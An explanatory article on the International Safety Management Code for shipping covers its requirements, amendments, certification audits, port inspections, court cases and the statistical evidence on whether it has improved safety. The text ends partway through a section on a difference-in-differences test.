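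Section 6 requires crew to be qualified and medically fit. There must be enough of them to operate the ship safely, but the section does not specify a number. The master must be "fully conversant" with the company's system. New crew must become familiar with their duties, and everyone must receive information in a language they understand.

Section 7 requires the company to write procedures and instructions for "key shipboard operations" and to assign the tasks to qualified people. It does not list these operations. Governments dropped the 1991 list of subjects when they wrote the Code, so the Code does not mention doors, even though a ferry's open doors were part of the reason for it.

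Section 8 requires the company to identify possible emergencies, plan its response and hold drills, but sets no frequency for the drills. Section 9 requires procedures for reporting and investigating accidents, hazardous situations and non-conformities, which are cases where objective evidence shows an unmet requirement. The company must correct the problem and try to stop it from happening again.

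Section 10 covers maintenance. Inspections should take place at "appropriate intervals", and the company must identify any equipment whose sudden failure could be dangerous. Section 11 requires the company to keep valid documents where people need them, in whatever form it "considers most effective", and to remove obsolete ones.

Section 12 requires internal audits on ships and ashore at least every 12 months, or 15 in exceptional circumstances. Auditors should be independent of the area they audit, unless the company is too small for that. Managers must correct any deficiencies the auditors find, and the company must periodically evaluate the whole system.

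The twelve sections set only one numerical limit, on the time between internal audits, and the 1993 version had none. The wording is broad because, as the preamble puts it, "no two shipping companies or shipowners are the same". The same few pages have to suit both a firm with one small freighter and a large cruise line.

The company's own manual supplies much of the missing detail, and auditors check the company against it. Suppose one company's manual requires crews to test a spare gas meter every week, and another's requires a test every month. If both crews test it every two weeks, only the crew with the weekly rule is in breach, although both do the same work. A company may therefore have reason to promise less in its manual.

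### From hazard to review

A hypothetical company shows how the sections fit together. It operates six bulk carriers, and its officers regularly climb into the ballast tanks to inspect the steel. The air in a closed tank can be deadly because rusting steel uses up oxygen. A person who enters may collapse without warning, and so may a colleague who rushes in to help. Seafarers call such a place an enclosed space. IMO's recommendations on entering enclosed spaces, Resolution A.1050(27), appear in The Nautical Institute's *Survivability Conventions Codes and Guides*. Section 1 of the Code requires the company to take relevant recommendations into account.

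The company first assesses the risk by rating severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. It forbids any job that scores above 8. Entering an untested tank scores 5 × 3 = 15. If the crew ventilates the tank, tests the air and posts an attendant at the hatch, the company lowers the likelihood rating to 1, which reduces the score to 5. The Code does not prescribe this method or any other. The company picks the scale, the ratings and the limit, so a manager who wanted to avoid the precautions could rate the likelihood as 1 from the start.

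Next, the company writes a procedure under section 7. Before anyone enters the tank, an officer must complete a permit that records the ventilation, air tests at several depths and the rescue equipment at the hatch. The attendant keeps in radio contact and must not enter the tank or leave their post. The master can stop the job at any time, even if this delays the ship. New crew learn the procedure before they take part, and an engineer regularly tests the gas meter and its spare.

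The crew then practises a rescue. SOLAS requires enclosed-space drills every two months, so the company cannot choose a longer interval. In the first drill, the crew takes 15 minutes to lift a dummy out of the tank because the stretcher does not fit through the hatch. Nobody had noticed this problem when reading the procedure. The company buys a narrower stretcher for each ship.

Some months later, while two men are inside a tank in port, an officer calls the attendant away to help with a delivery. The men come out unharmed, and a seaman reports the near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The attendant has signed the permit for the full hour, but the gangway log shows that he was at the gangway for 20 minutes of it. The company now has objective evidence of a non-conformity that an auditor who read only the permit would have missed.

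The ship had given one man two jobs, so this could happen again even if the company reprimanded the attendant and added another box to the permit. Section 9 requires measures to prevent a recurrence, so the company bans tank entry during deliveries and moves most inspections to days at sea. One ship is always too busy at sea for inspections, so the DPA uses the role's direct access to top management to ask them to pay for an extra seaman.

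The company replaces the old permit on all six ships, as section 11 requires. It also sends each master an account of the near miss. The Code does not expressly require a company to tell the masters of its other ships about one ship's near miss, even though Townsend's managers had failed to tell masters about earlier sailings with open doors.

Within 12 months, a manager from another department audits the ship. He compares several permits with other records and asks the attendant what he would do if an officer called him away. The master also reviews the system and reports its weaknesses to the office. When senior managers evaluate the system, they notice that three ships have reported no near misses all year. Those ships may be safer, or their crews may be afraid to report, so the managers send someone to talk to the crews. They also buy a remote camera that makes some tank entries unnecessary,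 and the company reassesses the remaining risk.

### How IMO changed the text

IMO has amended the Code five times, according to IMO's *The International Safety Management (ISM) Code*. Deutsche Flagge's *ISM Code / Amendment Status* records that the 2000 amendments mainly concerned certification and that the 2004 amendments changed only the certificate forms.

The December 2008 amendments, in force since 1 July 2010, changed companies' duties the most. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency explained them clause by clause in *International Safety Management (ISM) Code Amendments*.

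| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | "establish safeguards against all identified risks" | "assess all identified risks" and establish "appropriate safeguards" |
| Shipboard operations | Procedures "for the preparation of plans and instructions" | "procedures, plans and instructions, including checklists as appropriate" |
| Emergencies | Procedures to identify possible emergencies | Identify them, and establish procedures to respond |
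| Corrective action | Procedures for carrying it out | The same, with "measures intended to prevent recurrence" |
| Internal audits | No interval | At least every 12 months, with up to three months' grace in exceptional circumstances |
| Major non-conformity | A serious threat "and includes" a lack of effective implementation | A serious threat "or" a lack of effective implementation |

Some of these changes closed loopholes. The old section 7, read literally, required a company to have a procedure for preparing plans, but not the plans themselves. The old definition of a major non-conformity could also be read as requiring an auditor to find both a serious threat and a failure of the system, and the Maritime and Coastguard Agency thought some people had probably read it that way.

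The classification society ABS, in its *Guidance on the Revised ISM Code Clause 1.2.2.2*, called the duty to assess risks the first formal requirement of its kind but thought it was already implicit in the Code. The British regulator largely agreed. It did not expect British companies to need substantive changes, and it let them choose any method of assessment. Still, the amendment meant that an auditor could now ask to see the assessment as well as the safeguards.

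The duty covers only risks that the company has identified, and the clause does not specify how hard it must look for them. Other sections require it to identify possible emergencies and critical equipment, but these do not cover every risk. A company could therefore still act on the incentive that Coglianese and Lazer described, to leave hazards that are expensive to address out of its plan.

The latest amendments, from 2013, took effect in 2015. They require each ship to be "appropriately manned" for all aspects of safe operation and companies to check anyone to whom they delegate safety tasks. The Council of the European Union had earlier proposed changes concerning company duties and crewing.

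Because the Code is broad, IMO can also extend it to new hazards without amending it. For example, it has issued a resolution and guidelines on managing cyber risk through a company's existing SMS. Britain replaced its regulations implementing the Code on 31 March 2026 but left the Code's requirements unchanged, according to the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 708(M) Guidance on the merchant shipping international safety management regulations* (2026). IMO began a wider revision in 2025.

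### Is the Code goal-based?

The Code looks like a goal-based standard. It states objectives, lists "functional requirements" for the SMS, and lets the company decide the details of how to meet them. IMO also discourages flag states from adding much detail of their own. Its guidelines for flag states, *Resolution A.1188(33)* (2023), warn that prescriptive criteria may lead companies to adopt "solutions prepared by others" that do not suit their ships.

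But auditors check whether a company's safety management system complies with the Code, not whether the company is safe. The 2023 guidelines treat the Code's general objectives, such as safe working practices and appropriate safeguards, as guidance for companies. According to IMO, an auditor can determine whether a system achieves them only by checking that it complies with the Code's requirements, so flag states should not base detailed tests of conformity on them. Auditors do check that the system ensures compliance with mandatory rules and takes recommended standards into account.

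If a seaman dies in a ballast tank, an auditor can record a non-conformity when the company had not assessed the hazard, the crew had ignored the permit or nobody investigated the death. The death alone is not a non-conformity, even though preventing loss of life is one of the Code's objectives. A ship with no accidents can still fail an audit if its company has not carried out internal audits. The Code also sets no maximum level of risk.

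In Coglianese and Lazer's terms, the Code is management-based regulation with broad goals attached. IMO reserves the name "goal-based standards" for a different arrangement, which its *Goal-based standards* describes. Under it, classification societies write detailed construction rules for large oil tankers and bulk carriers, and IMO's audit teams check whether those rules meet stated functional requirements. An ISM auditor instead checks whether the company has a system with the required elements and whether people follow it.

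## Certificates, audits, port inspections and courts

Each company writes its own safety management system, so outside auditors have no common manual to check it against. Under the Code, flag states issue two certificates. The Document of Compliance (DOC) certifies that a company's system meets the Code. The Safety Management Certificate (SMC) certifies that the company and the officers of a particular ship follow that system. Each ship carries its own SMC and a copy of the company's DOC.

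### From interim certificate to renewal

A new company cannot prove that its system works because it has not yet operated any ships, so IMO allows interim certificates. Suppose the company with six bulk carriers from the earlier example has just started. The flag state can issue it an interim DOC after an auditor visits its office and checks that it has a system and a plan for meeting the full Code. Each ship can get an interim SMC if its master and officers know the system and the company has planned an internal audit of the ship within three months.

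The full certificates require evidence that the system has been in use.

| Stage | Company (DOC) | Ship (SMC) |
|---|---|---|
| Interim certificate | Up to 12 months | Up to 6 months, or 12 in special cases |
| Initial audit | After at least three months' operation ashore and on one ship of each type | After at least three months' operation on that ship |
| Full certificate | Up to five years | Up to five years |
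| Checks in between | Every year, within three months of the anniversary | At least one; if only one, between the second and third anniversaries |
| Renewal | Audit of the whole system before expiry | Same |

A DOC covers only the types of ship it lists, so a bulk carrier company that buys a tanker must have its system checked for tankers. A ship starts again with an interim SMC when it changes flag or moves to a new company. A ship that changes hands often may therefore spend long periods on interim certificates, which require a lighter check.

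Outside auditors visit the company's office every year, but after the initial audit they might board a particular ship only twice in five years. In the other years the company relies on its own internal audits.

### What auditors look for

IACS's *Procedural Requirements for ISM Code Certification* (2020) describes how members of the International Association of Classification Societies carry out audits for flag states. The auditor agrees a plan with the company, so the crew normally know when to expect a visit. On board, the auditor walks through the deck, engine room, bridge and accommodation. The auditor also interviews the crew, reads records and watches work or drills. Except during interim audits, the ship must be operating normally rather than in dry dock.

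Under IMO's 2023 guidelines for flag states, the auditor reads the safety manual before the audit and postpones the audit if the manual is inadequate. The auditor also reviews accident reports and the results of port inspections. Auditors need at least five years' relevant experience and four supervised training audits.

An audit is only a sample, and IACS warns that a report without non-conformities does not show that there are none. Suppose 5% of a ship's tank-entry permits are false and an auditor picks ten at random. The chance that all ten are genuine is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Even if the sample includes a false permit, the auditor may not notice.

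Auditors grade what they find. The mildest grade, an observation, is a statement of fact, often about a weakness that could cause problems later. The false tank-entry permit in the earlier example would be an ordinary non-conformity. If the ship never posted attendants, the auditor could record a major non-conformity for a systematic failure.

The company normally has three months to correct an ordinary non-conformity. The auditor can issue or renew a certificate in the meantime if the company has agreed a schedule, so a certificate can be valid even if the auditor found something wrong. If the auditor finds a major non-conformity, the ship cannot sail, and the auditor cannot issue or renew a certificate, until the company has removed any serious threat. The auditor then "downgrades" the finding, the company gets up to three months to finish the work, and another audit follows. The society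 must report every major non-conformity to the flag state, even if the company deals with it before the audit ends.

The Code requires flag states to withdraw a certificate if there is evidence of a major non-conformity or if the company does not request a periodic audit. A company that loses its DOC also loses the SMCs of all the ships under it, and it cannot go back to an interim DOC. For the company in the example, this would stop all six ships. Such a severe penalty gives companies a strong reason to correct problems, but it may also make auditors reluctant to report findings that could lead to it.

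### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Flag states can audit companies themselves, but many delegate the work to recognized organizations. The company typically chooses one from its flag state's list, applies for the audit and pays for it. A strict audit might delay a ship, and the company could switch to a competitor next time. The organization has more income to lose if it also surveys the company's hulls. A lenient audit may never come to light, because most badly managed ships complete most of their voyages, and after an accident the cause may look like a mistake by the crew.

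Careless societies face only a limited threat of being sued, though defenders of the arrangement point to this risk. Mendoza Garcia considers claims in contract and in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The shipowner has a contract with the society but may be content with a lenient audit. Other victims usually have to sue in tort. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), the House of Lords held that a society owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost after its surveyor had allowed a damaged ship to sail.

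A society also has a reputation to protect. The Paris MoU ranks recognized organizations based on port inspections. Its *Annual report 2007* places Det Norske Veritas, Germanischer Lloyd and Registro Italiano Navale among the best performers, and North Korea's Korea Classification Society and the American-based International Register of Shipping at the bottom. The ranking probably matters to a society whose clients want to impress insurers and cargo owners, but it may matter little to one whose clients want a cheap certificate. In the same report, the Paris MoU complains that "fly-by-night" organizations were helping some owners to operate unsafe ships.

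The remaining defence is supervision by the flag state, which stays responsible for the certificates issued in its name. SOLAS makes IMO's code for recognized organizations compulsory, and IMO's guidelines require the staff who sell advice on safety management to be independent of the staff who certify it. This prevents auditors from certifying systems they advised on, but one organization can still earn money from both services. A flag state that competes for shipowners may also be reluctant to supervise their auditors closely.

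*Proposals to improve the implementation of the ISM Code by Administrations* (2026), from the shipowners' International Chamber of Shipping, asked IMO to tell flag states to check periodically that recognized organizations do their ISM Code work properly. It also asked that auditors impose nothing beyond the Code, and that companies get more time for internal audits and corrections in some circumstances. Owners have a fair complaint if an auditor invents requirements, but they could make the same complaint about an auditor who is simply more demanding than competitors.

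### What a port inspector can judge

Shipowners do not choose port inspectors, so the inspectors are a useful check on the auditors. However, inspectors may have only a few hours on board. They can see whether the certificates are valid, ask the master about the safety management system, start a fire pump or watch a drill, but they cannot visit the company's office.

Inspectors therefore tend to start from visible defects. According to IMO guidance reproduced by Risk4Sea, an inspector who initially finds no technical or operational deficiencies does not need to consider the ISM Code. But if, for example, the emergency fire pump does not start although the log records a successful test the day before, the inspector has evidence about management as well as about the pump.

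An inspector and the ship's auditor may disagree about whether a failure is a major non-conformity. IACS accepts that the inspector then decides what to do, while the auditor explains the disagreement in writing and informs the flag state. In the Paris MoU region, the flag state or recognized organization can also ask for a review of a detention. Only five did so in 2007, when the region's inspectors detained ships 1,250 times. Reviewers found three of the five detentions unjustified and supported one, and the remaining case was closed for lack of information.

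The Paris MoU has run three special campaigns on the Code. The campaigns of 1998 and 2002 mainly checked that ships had a safety management system at all. The 2002 campaign began on 1 July, the day the Code became compulsory for the second group of ships. MarineLink (2002) reported that inspectors would use a standard form, grant no extensions and treat failures in critical areas as grounds for detention.

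The third campaign ran from September to November 2007, jointly with the Tokyo MoU, the equivalent group in the Asia-Pacific region. This time inspectors tried to find out whether the system worked in practice or was a "paper exercise". They checked, for example, whether the master knew the system well and whether the crew could communicate while carrying out their duties under it. The Paris group reported these results for its own region:

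| Result, September to November 2007 | Number |
|---|---|
| Ships inspected | 5,120 |
| Inspections | 5,427 |
| Inspections that found ISM deficiencies | 1,031 (19%) |
| ISM non-conformities | 1,868 |
| Detentions with at least one major ISM non-conformity | 176 (3.2% of inspections) |

The most common major non-conformities concerned maintenance, emergency preparation, and reports of accidents and non-conformities. By 2007 the Code had covered most large cargo ships for at least five years, so most of the ships with deficiencies presumably had valid certificates. The average detention rate during the campaign was 5.4%, but eight flags, including Albania, Sierra Leone and Slovakia, had rates of at least 16.2%.

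These figures show that certified systems often had faults that an inspector could find quickly. They are less useful for judging whether the Code had made ships safer. Inspectors were looking for management failures, which probably helps to explain why they recorded 50.9% more of them in 2007 than in 2006. IMO's *Assessment of the impact and effectiveness of implementation of the ISM Code* (2005), by a group of experts, had already warned that detention records could not easily separate the Code's effects from those of other rules. An IMO study in 2024 examined the question again using audit and detention data for 2013 to 2023.

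Lee (2016), in *A study on the effectiveness of the ISM Code*, compared successive audits and port inspections of the same ships, carried out within either 180 or 365 days of each other. Lee reasoned that if the system worked, each check should improve the results of the next. Audits appeared to improve safety management broadly, but only over the longer period. Port inspections had a faster effect, mostly limited to maintenance and documentation. Lee concluded that the two complement each other and that the Code was "partially working". But every ship in the comparison had both kinds of check, so the study cannot show how ships would have performed without them.

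### Safety management systems in court

Courts usually examine a company's system after something has gone wrong. Many contracts for carrying goods by sea include the Hague Rules, a 1924 international convention, or their later version, the Hague-Visby Rules. These rules require the carrier to exercise "due diligence", or reasonable care, to make the ship seaworthy before and at the beginning of the voyage. A seaworthy ship needs a competent crew and adequate documents as well as a sound hull. If the cargo's owner proves that unseaworthiness caused the loss, the carrier must prove that it took reasonable care. If it cannot, it loses defences that might have excused it, including one for fire.

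The car carrier Eurasian Dream caught fire in July 1998 while unloading at Sharjah, in the United Arab Emirates. Dock workers were refuelling some cars and jump-starting others in the same area, and the fire started after someone poured fuel into a carburettor. According to a summary of the 2002 judgment in the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime cases, the court found that some fire extinguishers were defective, that nobody used one while the fire was small, and that the managers had not trained the crew properly for such a fire. The ship had a large quantity of irrelevant or obsolete documents but no concise fire manual of its own. The carrier had a manual for such ships that prohibited this kind of refuelling, but there was no copy on board.

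The judge, Mr Justice Cresswell, held that the ship was unseaworthy and the carrier liable. *Hague/Hague Visby Rules* (2002), by the shipowners' liability insurer Steamship Mutual, notes that the ship did not yet need ISM certificates, but that the judge still expected the kind of documents the Code requires, with instructions based on that ship's risks. It also draws attention to the radios. The ship had four, which met the prescriptive SOLAS rule, but this was not enough, because the crew were using three of them to take on fuel when the fire broke out. The volume of paperwork did not help the carrier either, because the crew could not easily find what they needed in it.

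In 2001 Mendoza Garcia asked whether courts would assume that a company had exercised due diligence if it complied with the Code. Britain's Supreme Court has since shown that even a good system may not be enough. In May 2011 the container ship CMA CGM Libra ran aground on a shoal while leaving Xiamen, in China, after its master steered outside the marked channel. A notice on board warned that many depths in the area were shallower than the chart showed, but the officers had not marked this on the chart or in their passage plan.

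In *Alize 1954 and another v Allianz Elementar Versicherungs AG and others*, the shipowners argued that they had provided competent officers, a proper system for planning voyages and regular audits of it. The cargo owners' expert witness did not criticise the system or the audits. But Lord Hamblen (2021) held that a proper system was only part of the carrier's obligation, and that the shipowners were responsible for their officers' carelessness in preparing the ship for its voyage. The shipowners therefore could not recover about $800,000 from cargo owners who had refused to share the costs of the rescue.

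A carrier's safety management system can still determine the outcome of a case if the crew's mistake comes after departure. The Hague Rules generally excuse a carrier for negligent navigation during the voyage, but Hamblen wrote that the carrier loses this defence if the mistake resulted from its failure to have proper systems.

Claimants have a reason to look for such failures. Steamship Mutual's *The ISM Code And Contractual Exclusions In Bills Of Lading And Charterparties* (2003) reports that claimants regularly asked for all of an owner's ISM documents early in a case. Many contracts for hiring ships also contained a BIMCO clause that made the owner pay for losses caused by a breach of the Code. Steamship Mutual advised owners that good records would make these claims easier to defend. It was also fairly confident that one crew member's failure to follow the system would rarely put a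 compliant owner in breach. The 2021 judgment contradicts this where the failure makes the ship unseaworthy before it sails.

A claimant's lawyers may study a company's records much more closely than an auditor who takes a small sample. This gives a company a reason to follow its manual, but perhaps also to discourage frank near-miss reports, which could later become evidence. Ignoring reports is also risky, because maritime law often lets an owner cap the damages it pays, but not if it was personally at fault. Mendoza Garcia expected the designated person's link to senior management to make it harder for some owners to claim that they had not known about a problem.

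### Oil companies' own checks on tankers

Oil companies have built a separate system for inspecting the tankers they hire. In 1993 their association, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum (OCIMF), started a shared inspection programme called SIRE. A member company commissions an accredited inspector, who boards the tanker and works through a standard set of questions. Other members can read the report before they hire the ship. OCIMF does not pass or fail the tanker, and each oil company decides whether to hire it.

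In 2004 OCIMF added Tanker Management and Self Assessment (TMSA), which covers the company that operates the ship. The operator rates its own management on a four-level scale in subjects such as maintenance, navigation and accident investigation. The third edition, from 2017, has 13 subjects. An operator might reach a low level by having a procedure for entering tanks, and a higher one by analysing near misses across its fleet and changing the procedure in response. Operators have an incentive to rate themselves generously, but an oil company can check the ratings against SIRE reports or by sending its own staff to the operator's office.

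The dates of SIRE and TMSA only partly support the view that oil companies distrust ISM certificates. SIRE began in the year IMO adopted the Code, so it cannot have been a reaction to poor ISM audits. TMSA came two years after the Code had reached its second group of ships, and is better evidence that customers found a DOC insufficient. But they could find it insufficient without distrusting it, because a DOC was never designed to show which of two certified companies is better managed. Oil companies also have more to lose than most customers, because a spill from a hired tanker can damage their reputation as well as the shipowner's.

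These customers have some advantages over a flag state. They can refuse to hire a tanker without proving that it broke a rule, and an operator that depends on them cannot avoid their checks by changing flag. Government inspectors have also drawn on their knowledge. In April 2007 the Paris MoU used a course developed with OCIMF to train port inspectors to examine tankers. But these customer checks depend on large customers that care about a ship's safety and share what they learn. An old freighter that carries cheap cargo for many small customers may face no comparable check.

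## What accident and loss statistics show

Far fewer ships are lost now than when IMO adopted the Code. During the 1990s the world fleet lost more than 200 ships a year, according to Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2025* (2025), an insurer's annual report. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024) reports 26 losses for 2023. Both figures cover ships over 100 gross tons and count total losses, meaning ships that sank or would have cost too much to repair. The Code's contribution to this decline is much harder to determine.

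### Losses and incidents

Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026) raises the number of losses for 2023 from 26 to 56. Its data supplier, Lloyd's List Intelligence, changed its methods in 2025, added sources and rechecked earlier years. It found more losses, particularly among ships that did not trade internationally. The supplier also records a total loss only after owners have given up on salvage and repair, so the count for a recent year tends to rise later.

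The table compares the new counts with earlier ones from IMO, Allianz's *Shipping losses fall, but Ukraine war, costly issues with large vessels* (2022) and *Allianz Safety and Shipping Review 2025*, a summary by the marine surveyors' institute IIMS.

| Year of loss | Earlier counts | Count in the 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 54 | 91 |
| 2023 | 26, then 35 | 56 |
| 2024 | 27 | 79 |
| 2025 | – | 43 |

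The 43 losses for 2025 would be the lowest figure of the decade, but the first counts for 2023 and 2024 also looked like record lows. Averages over several years are more reliable. On the new counts, the fleet lost an average of 111 ships a year from 2016 to 2020 and 70 a year from 2021 to 2025.

The number of merchant ships grew by 63% over two decades, according to statistics cited in *A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* (Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo, 2023). If losses fell from 200 to 70 a year while the fleet grew by that much, the loss rate per ship fell by almost 80%. This estimate is rough because the periods do not match exactly, but it probably understates the decline because recent counts are more thorough. The loss totals also include vessels outside the Code, such as fishing vessels, which accounted for 141 of the 905 losses between 2016 and 2025.

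Incidents show no such decline. IMO's 2024 study reports that serious casualties rose by 6%, from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. "Serious" may be too strong, since these figures are Allianz's count of all reported incidents, more than half of which in 2025 were machinery damage or failure. The count reached 3,353 in 2024 and fell to 2,818 in 2025, close to the ten-year average of about 2,870.

Adjusting for fleet size gives a slightly better picture. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) uses a simple indicator:

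accidents per 1,000 ships = (reported accidents ÷ number of ships) × 1,000

Mok and colleagues calculated it for 2014 to 2020 and found a downward trend for both the European and the world fleets. But they also cite Lloyd's List Intelligence, which found little change in the world's incident rate between 2012 and 2020.

Reporting habits make any trend in incidents hard to interpret. Over the past decade, Allianz Commercial counted 5,953 incidents and 57 total losses around the British Isles, the North Sea and the Bay of Biscay. In the region covering South China, Indochina, Indonesia and the Philippines, it counted 2,603 incidents and 255 losses. That is about one loss for every 104 incidents in the European region and one for every 10 in the Asian one. Older ships and slower rescue may explain part of the gap, but many minor incidents in Asia probably go unreported. If owners there began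 to report them, the worldwide incident count would rise even if shipping had not become more dangerous.

The same problem may affect an earlier set of figures. In 2008 the International Union of Marine Insurance reported that total losses had fallen since 1998 but that serious losses, such as those from collisions, had increased more than fourfold. Bhattacharya cites this as conflicting evidence on the Code. Perhaps more ships were surviving accidents that would once have sunk them. But it seems unlikely that danger rose fourfold in ten years while sinkings fell, so changes in recording or repair costs may also have contributed.

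Ship loss statistics also leave out most deaths at work, such as a seaman suffocating in a ballast tank, because the ship is usually not lost. IMO's study cites figures from InterManager, an association of ship managers, that show no noticeable decrease in deaths and accidents involving falls, enclosed spaces and lifeboats between 2013 and 2023. A company's own procedures are supposed to control these hazards, so the figures may be a better test of the Code than sinkings, which also depend heavily on the strength of the hull.

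### Studies of accidents before and after 1998

The best-known study in the Code's favour is *Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period* (Tzannatos and Kokotos, 2009). It covers 268 accidents on Greek-flagged ships between 1993 and 2006, all serious enough for the Hellenic Coast Guard to investigate formally. Investigators had attributed each accident either to a person, such as the master, an engineer or a pilot, or to a non-human source.

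Tzannatos and Kokotos used a classification tree, which divides the data by the variable that best separates human-caused accidents from others, then repeats the process within each group. The tree divided the data first by whether the accident happened before or after the Code took effect. This variable therefore separated the two kinds of accident better than the other variables, which included the ship's type, size and age, and the location.

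| Accidents attributed to people | Before the Code | After the Code |
|---|---|---|
| All ships | 63.9% | 51.7% |
| Tankers and passenger ferries | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Other ships | 49.3% | 48.7% |

These figures are shares of accidents, not accident rates, so the human-caused share can fall because people cause fewer accidents or because other accidents become more common. The published percentages work out to 76 human-caused accidents out of 119 before the Code and 77 out of 149 afterwards. If the dividing line was July 1998, the earlier period lasted five and a half years and the later one eight and a half. On that assumption, human-caused accidents fell from about 14 a year to 9, while other accidents stayed at roughly 8 a year. These rates are more encouraging than the shares alone, but they do not account for changes in the size of the Greek fleet.

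The result is also fragile. If nothing had changed, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time (p = 0.045), just under the usual 5% threshold. If the coast guard had blamed a person for one more of the later accidents, the p-value would have been about 0.058. The "non-human" group includes accidents whose source investigators could not identify, so a single inconclusive investigation could have brought the p-value below the threshold.

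Bhattacharya calls the analysis rigorous but narrow, because it left out market conditions and other inspections, such as those by oil companies. The objection is serious because nearly all the improvement came from tankers, which oil companies were inspecting, and passenger ferries, which had to meet new stability rules. The lack of improvement on other ships is also hard to interpret, since general cargo and container ships did not need certificates until 2002.

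Mok and colleagues summarise a later study by Kokotos of accidents on the Greek coast from 1995 to 2011. The study again found a significant reduction in human-caused accidents, but Kokotos concluded that the Code had not worked satisfactorily.

Mok and colleagues' own study has a comparison group, which the Greek study lacked. They used 32 years of accident records from Korean waters and compared merchant ships with fishing boats, which the Code does not cover. They divided the records into four periods of eight years:

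| Period | Average adjusted accident count, Korean merchant fleet |
|---|---|
| 1989–1996 | 143.1 |
| 1997–2004 | 132.5 |
| 2005–2012 | 123.8 |
| 2013–2020 | 126.9 |

The differences between these averages were not statistically significant. Accidents that officials classed as "less serious" rose by 58% between the last two periods while more serious ones declined, so the averages may hide some improvement. Merchant ships also did significantly better than fishing boats in every comparison, which Mok and colleagues take as support for the Code. An earlier Korean study by Noh and Kim, which they cite, found that ships covered by the Code had 12.1% fewer accidents over seven years than ships outside it.

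Fishing boats are a weak comparison group, however, because their work differs from that of cargo ships and, as Mok and colleagues acknowledge, complex social and economic changes affected the fishing data. The statistical test is also questionable because they first sorted the years in each period from most accidents to fewest, then compared the worst year of one period with the worst year of the other, and so on down the list. This hides the ordinary variation between years and can make a difference look more certain than it is.

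They then compared Korean merchant ships with the world's merchant fleet. Serious accidents in the world fleet fell significantly, even after adjusting for fleet size, but the Korean fleet did not match this improvement. The Code applied to both fleets, so something else must explain the difference, such as enforcement, traffic or reporting.

Knapp and Franses (2009), in *Does ratification matter and do major conventions improve safety and decrease pollution*, used a much larger dataset of 50,367 casualties worldwide between 1977 and 2007. They modelled the monthly casualty rate roughly as follows:

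log(casualty rate) = a + b × ISM + effects of other rules + other factors

"ISM" is 0 before the Code takes effect and 1 afterwards, so b measures the change associated with the Code. The other factors include the age and size of ships, shipping earnings, the season, port inspections and the casualty rates of the previous two months.

The estimate of b was −0.239 for very serious casualties, −0.240 for serious ones and −0.358 for less serious ones. Under the usual interpretation of a logarithmic model, these estimates correspond to immediate falls of about 21%, 21% and 30%. All three are statistically significant but imprecise. For very serious casualties, the margin of error ranges from a fall of about 3% to a fall of about 36%.

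This is probably the strongest statistical evidence for the Code, because the model controls for many other influences. But Knapp and Franses found the decrease mainly among dry bulk carriers and general cargo ships, and not among tankers, container ships or passenger ships. The Greek study found nearly the opposite. Both results can be true, since the first concerns the number of casualties and the second the share attributed to people, but neither confirms the other.

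### What else changed

Governments and oil companies introduced many other safety measures around the time of the Code. The table gives some of the dates that Knapp and Franses list.

| Change | Start | Main ships affected |
|---|---|---|
| Oil companies' shared inspections (SIRE) | January 1993 | Tankers |
| First rules to phase out single-hull tankers | July 1993 | Tankers |
| Port inspections under the Tokyo MoU | January 1994 | All foreign ships in the region |
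| Closer surveys of hulls for corrosion | January 1996 | Bulk carriers and tankers |
| Revised international training standards | February 1997 | All |
| Stronger stability rules after the Estonia | July 1997 | Passenger ships |
| **ISM Code, first deadline** | July 1998 | Passenger ships, tankers, bulk carriers |
| New life-saving and fire safety rules | July 1998 | Various |
| Extra safety rules for bulk carriers | July 1999 | Bulk carriers |
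| **ISM Code, second deadline** | July 2002 | Other cargo ships |

A double hull can keep oil in the cargo tanks after a collision even if the company manages its crew badly. New life-saving and fire safety rules came into force on the same day as the Code. Because these changes began together, a statistical model can separate their effects only by using the Code's later deadline.

Companies may also have started preparing for the Code before the deadline. Knapp and Franses found fewer very serious and serious casualties in the years between the Code's adoption and its entry into force. Early preparation would explain this, but so would several other measures in the table. If companies did prepare early, comparing accidents before and after July 1998 would understate the Code's effect.

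Lloyd's List Intelligence attributes the fall in losses between 2012 and 2020 to better ship construction, digital systems, closer supervision and an improved safety culture. The Code might have contributed to the improvement in safety culture. Younger ships are a less convincing explanation for the most recent decline, because the world fleet's average age had risen to 23 years by 2025, according to Allianz Commercial.

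The Code can also change the data that researchers use to judge it. A company that starts to follow the Code's reporting rules properly may record more accidents than before, while a company that punishes people for reporting accidents may record few even if many occur. IMO made accident reports from flag states compulsory in 2010, which probably made its database more complete.

Port inspection results cannot fill this gap in the evidence. *Transforming Maritime Safety Culture* (Lappalainen, 2008) reports that Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency tried to use them in a study it presented in 2008, but had no useful data from before 1998. The agency concluded that shipping had become safer and cleaner but could not isolate the ISM Code's contribution. Tzannatos and Kokotos describe another project, from 2007, which found that port authorities recorded deficiencies inconsistently and that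 even an inspector's mood could affect the results. Lee's comparison of audits with port inspections did not need older data, but it did not measure accidents.

Lappalainen reports that Phil Anderson, who carried out a large international survey on the Code, found no adequate hard data on its benefits, and neither did IMO's expert group of 2005.

In 2011 the Australian Transport Safety Bureau published *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems*, by M. Thomas, which covered shipping and several other industries. IMO's 2024 study cites it to support the view that most research on the Code's specific benefits has been inconclusive. Thomas also found that a safety management system depends on the effort people put in across the whole system. This seems plausible, but it makes the systems hard to evaluate. A supporter can blame any failure on a lack of effort, and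 a study that only records which companies hold certificates does not measure effort.

### A test using the two deadlines

The Code's staggered start offers a better way to estimate its effect. For four years, ships with the 1998 deadline had to comply while ships with the 2002 deadline did not. A researcher could compare how accident rates changed in the two groups, a method known as difference-in-differences:

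estimated effect = (change among ships with the 1998 deadline) − (change among ships with the 2002 deadline)

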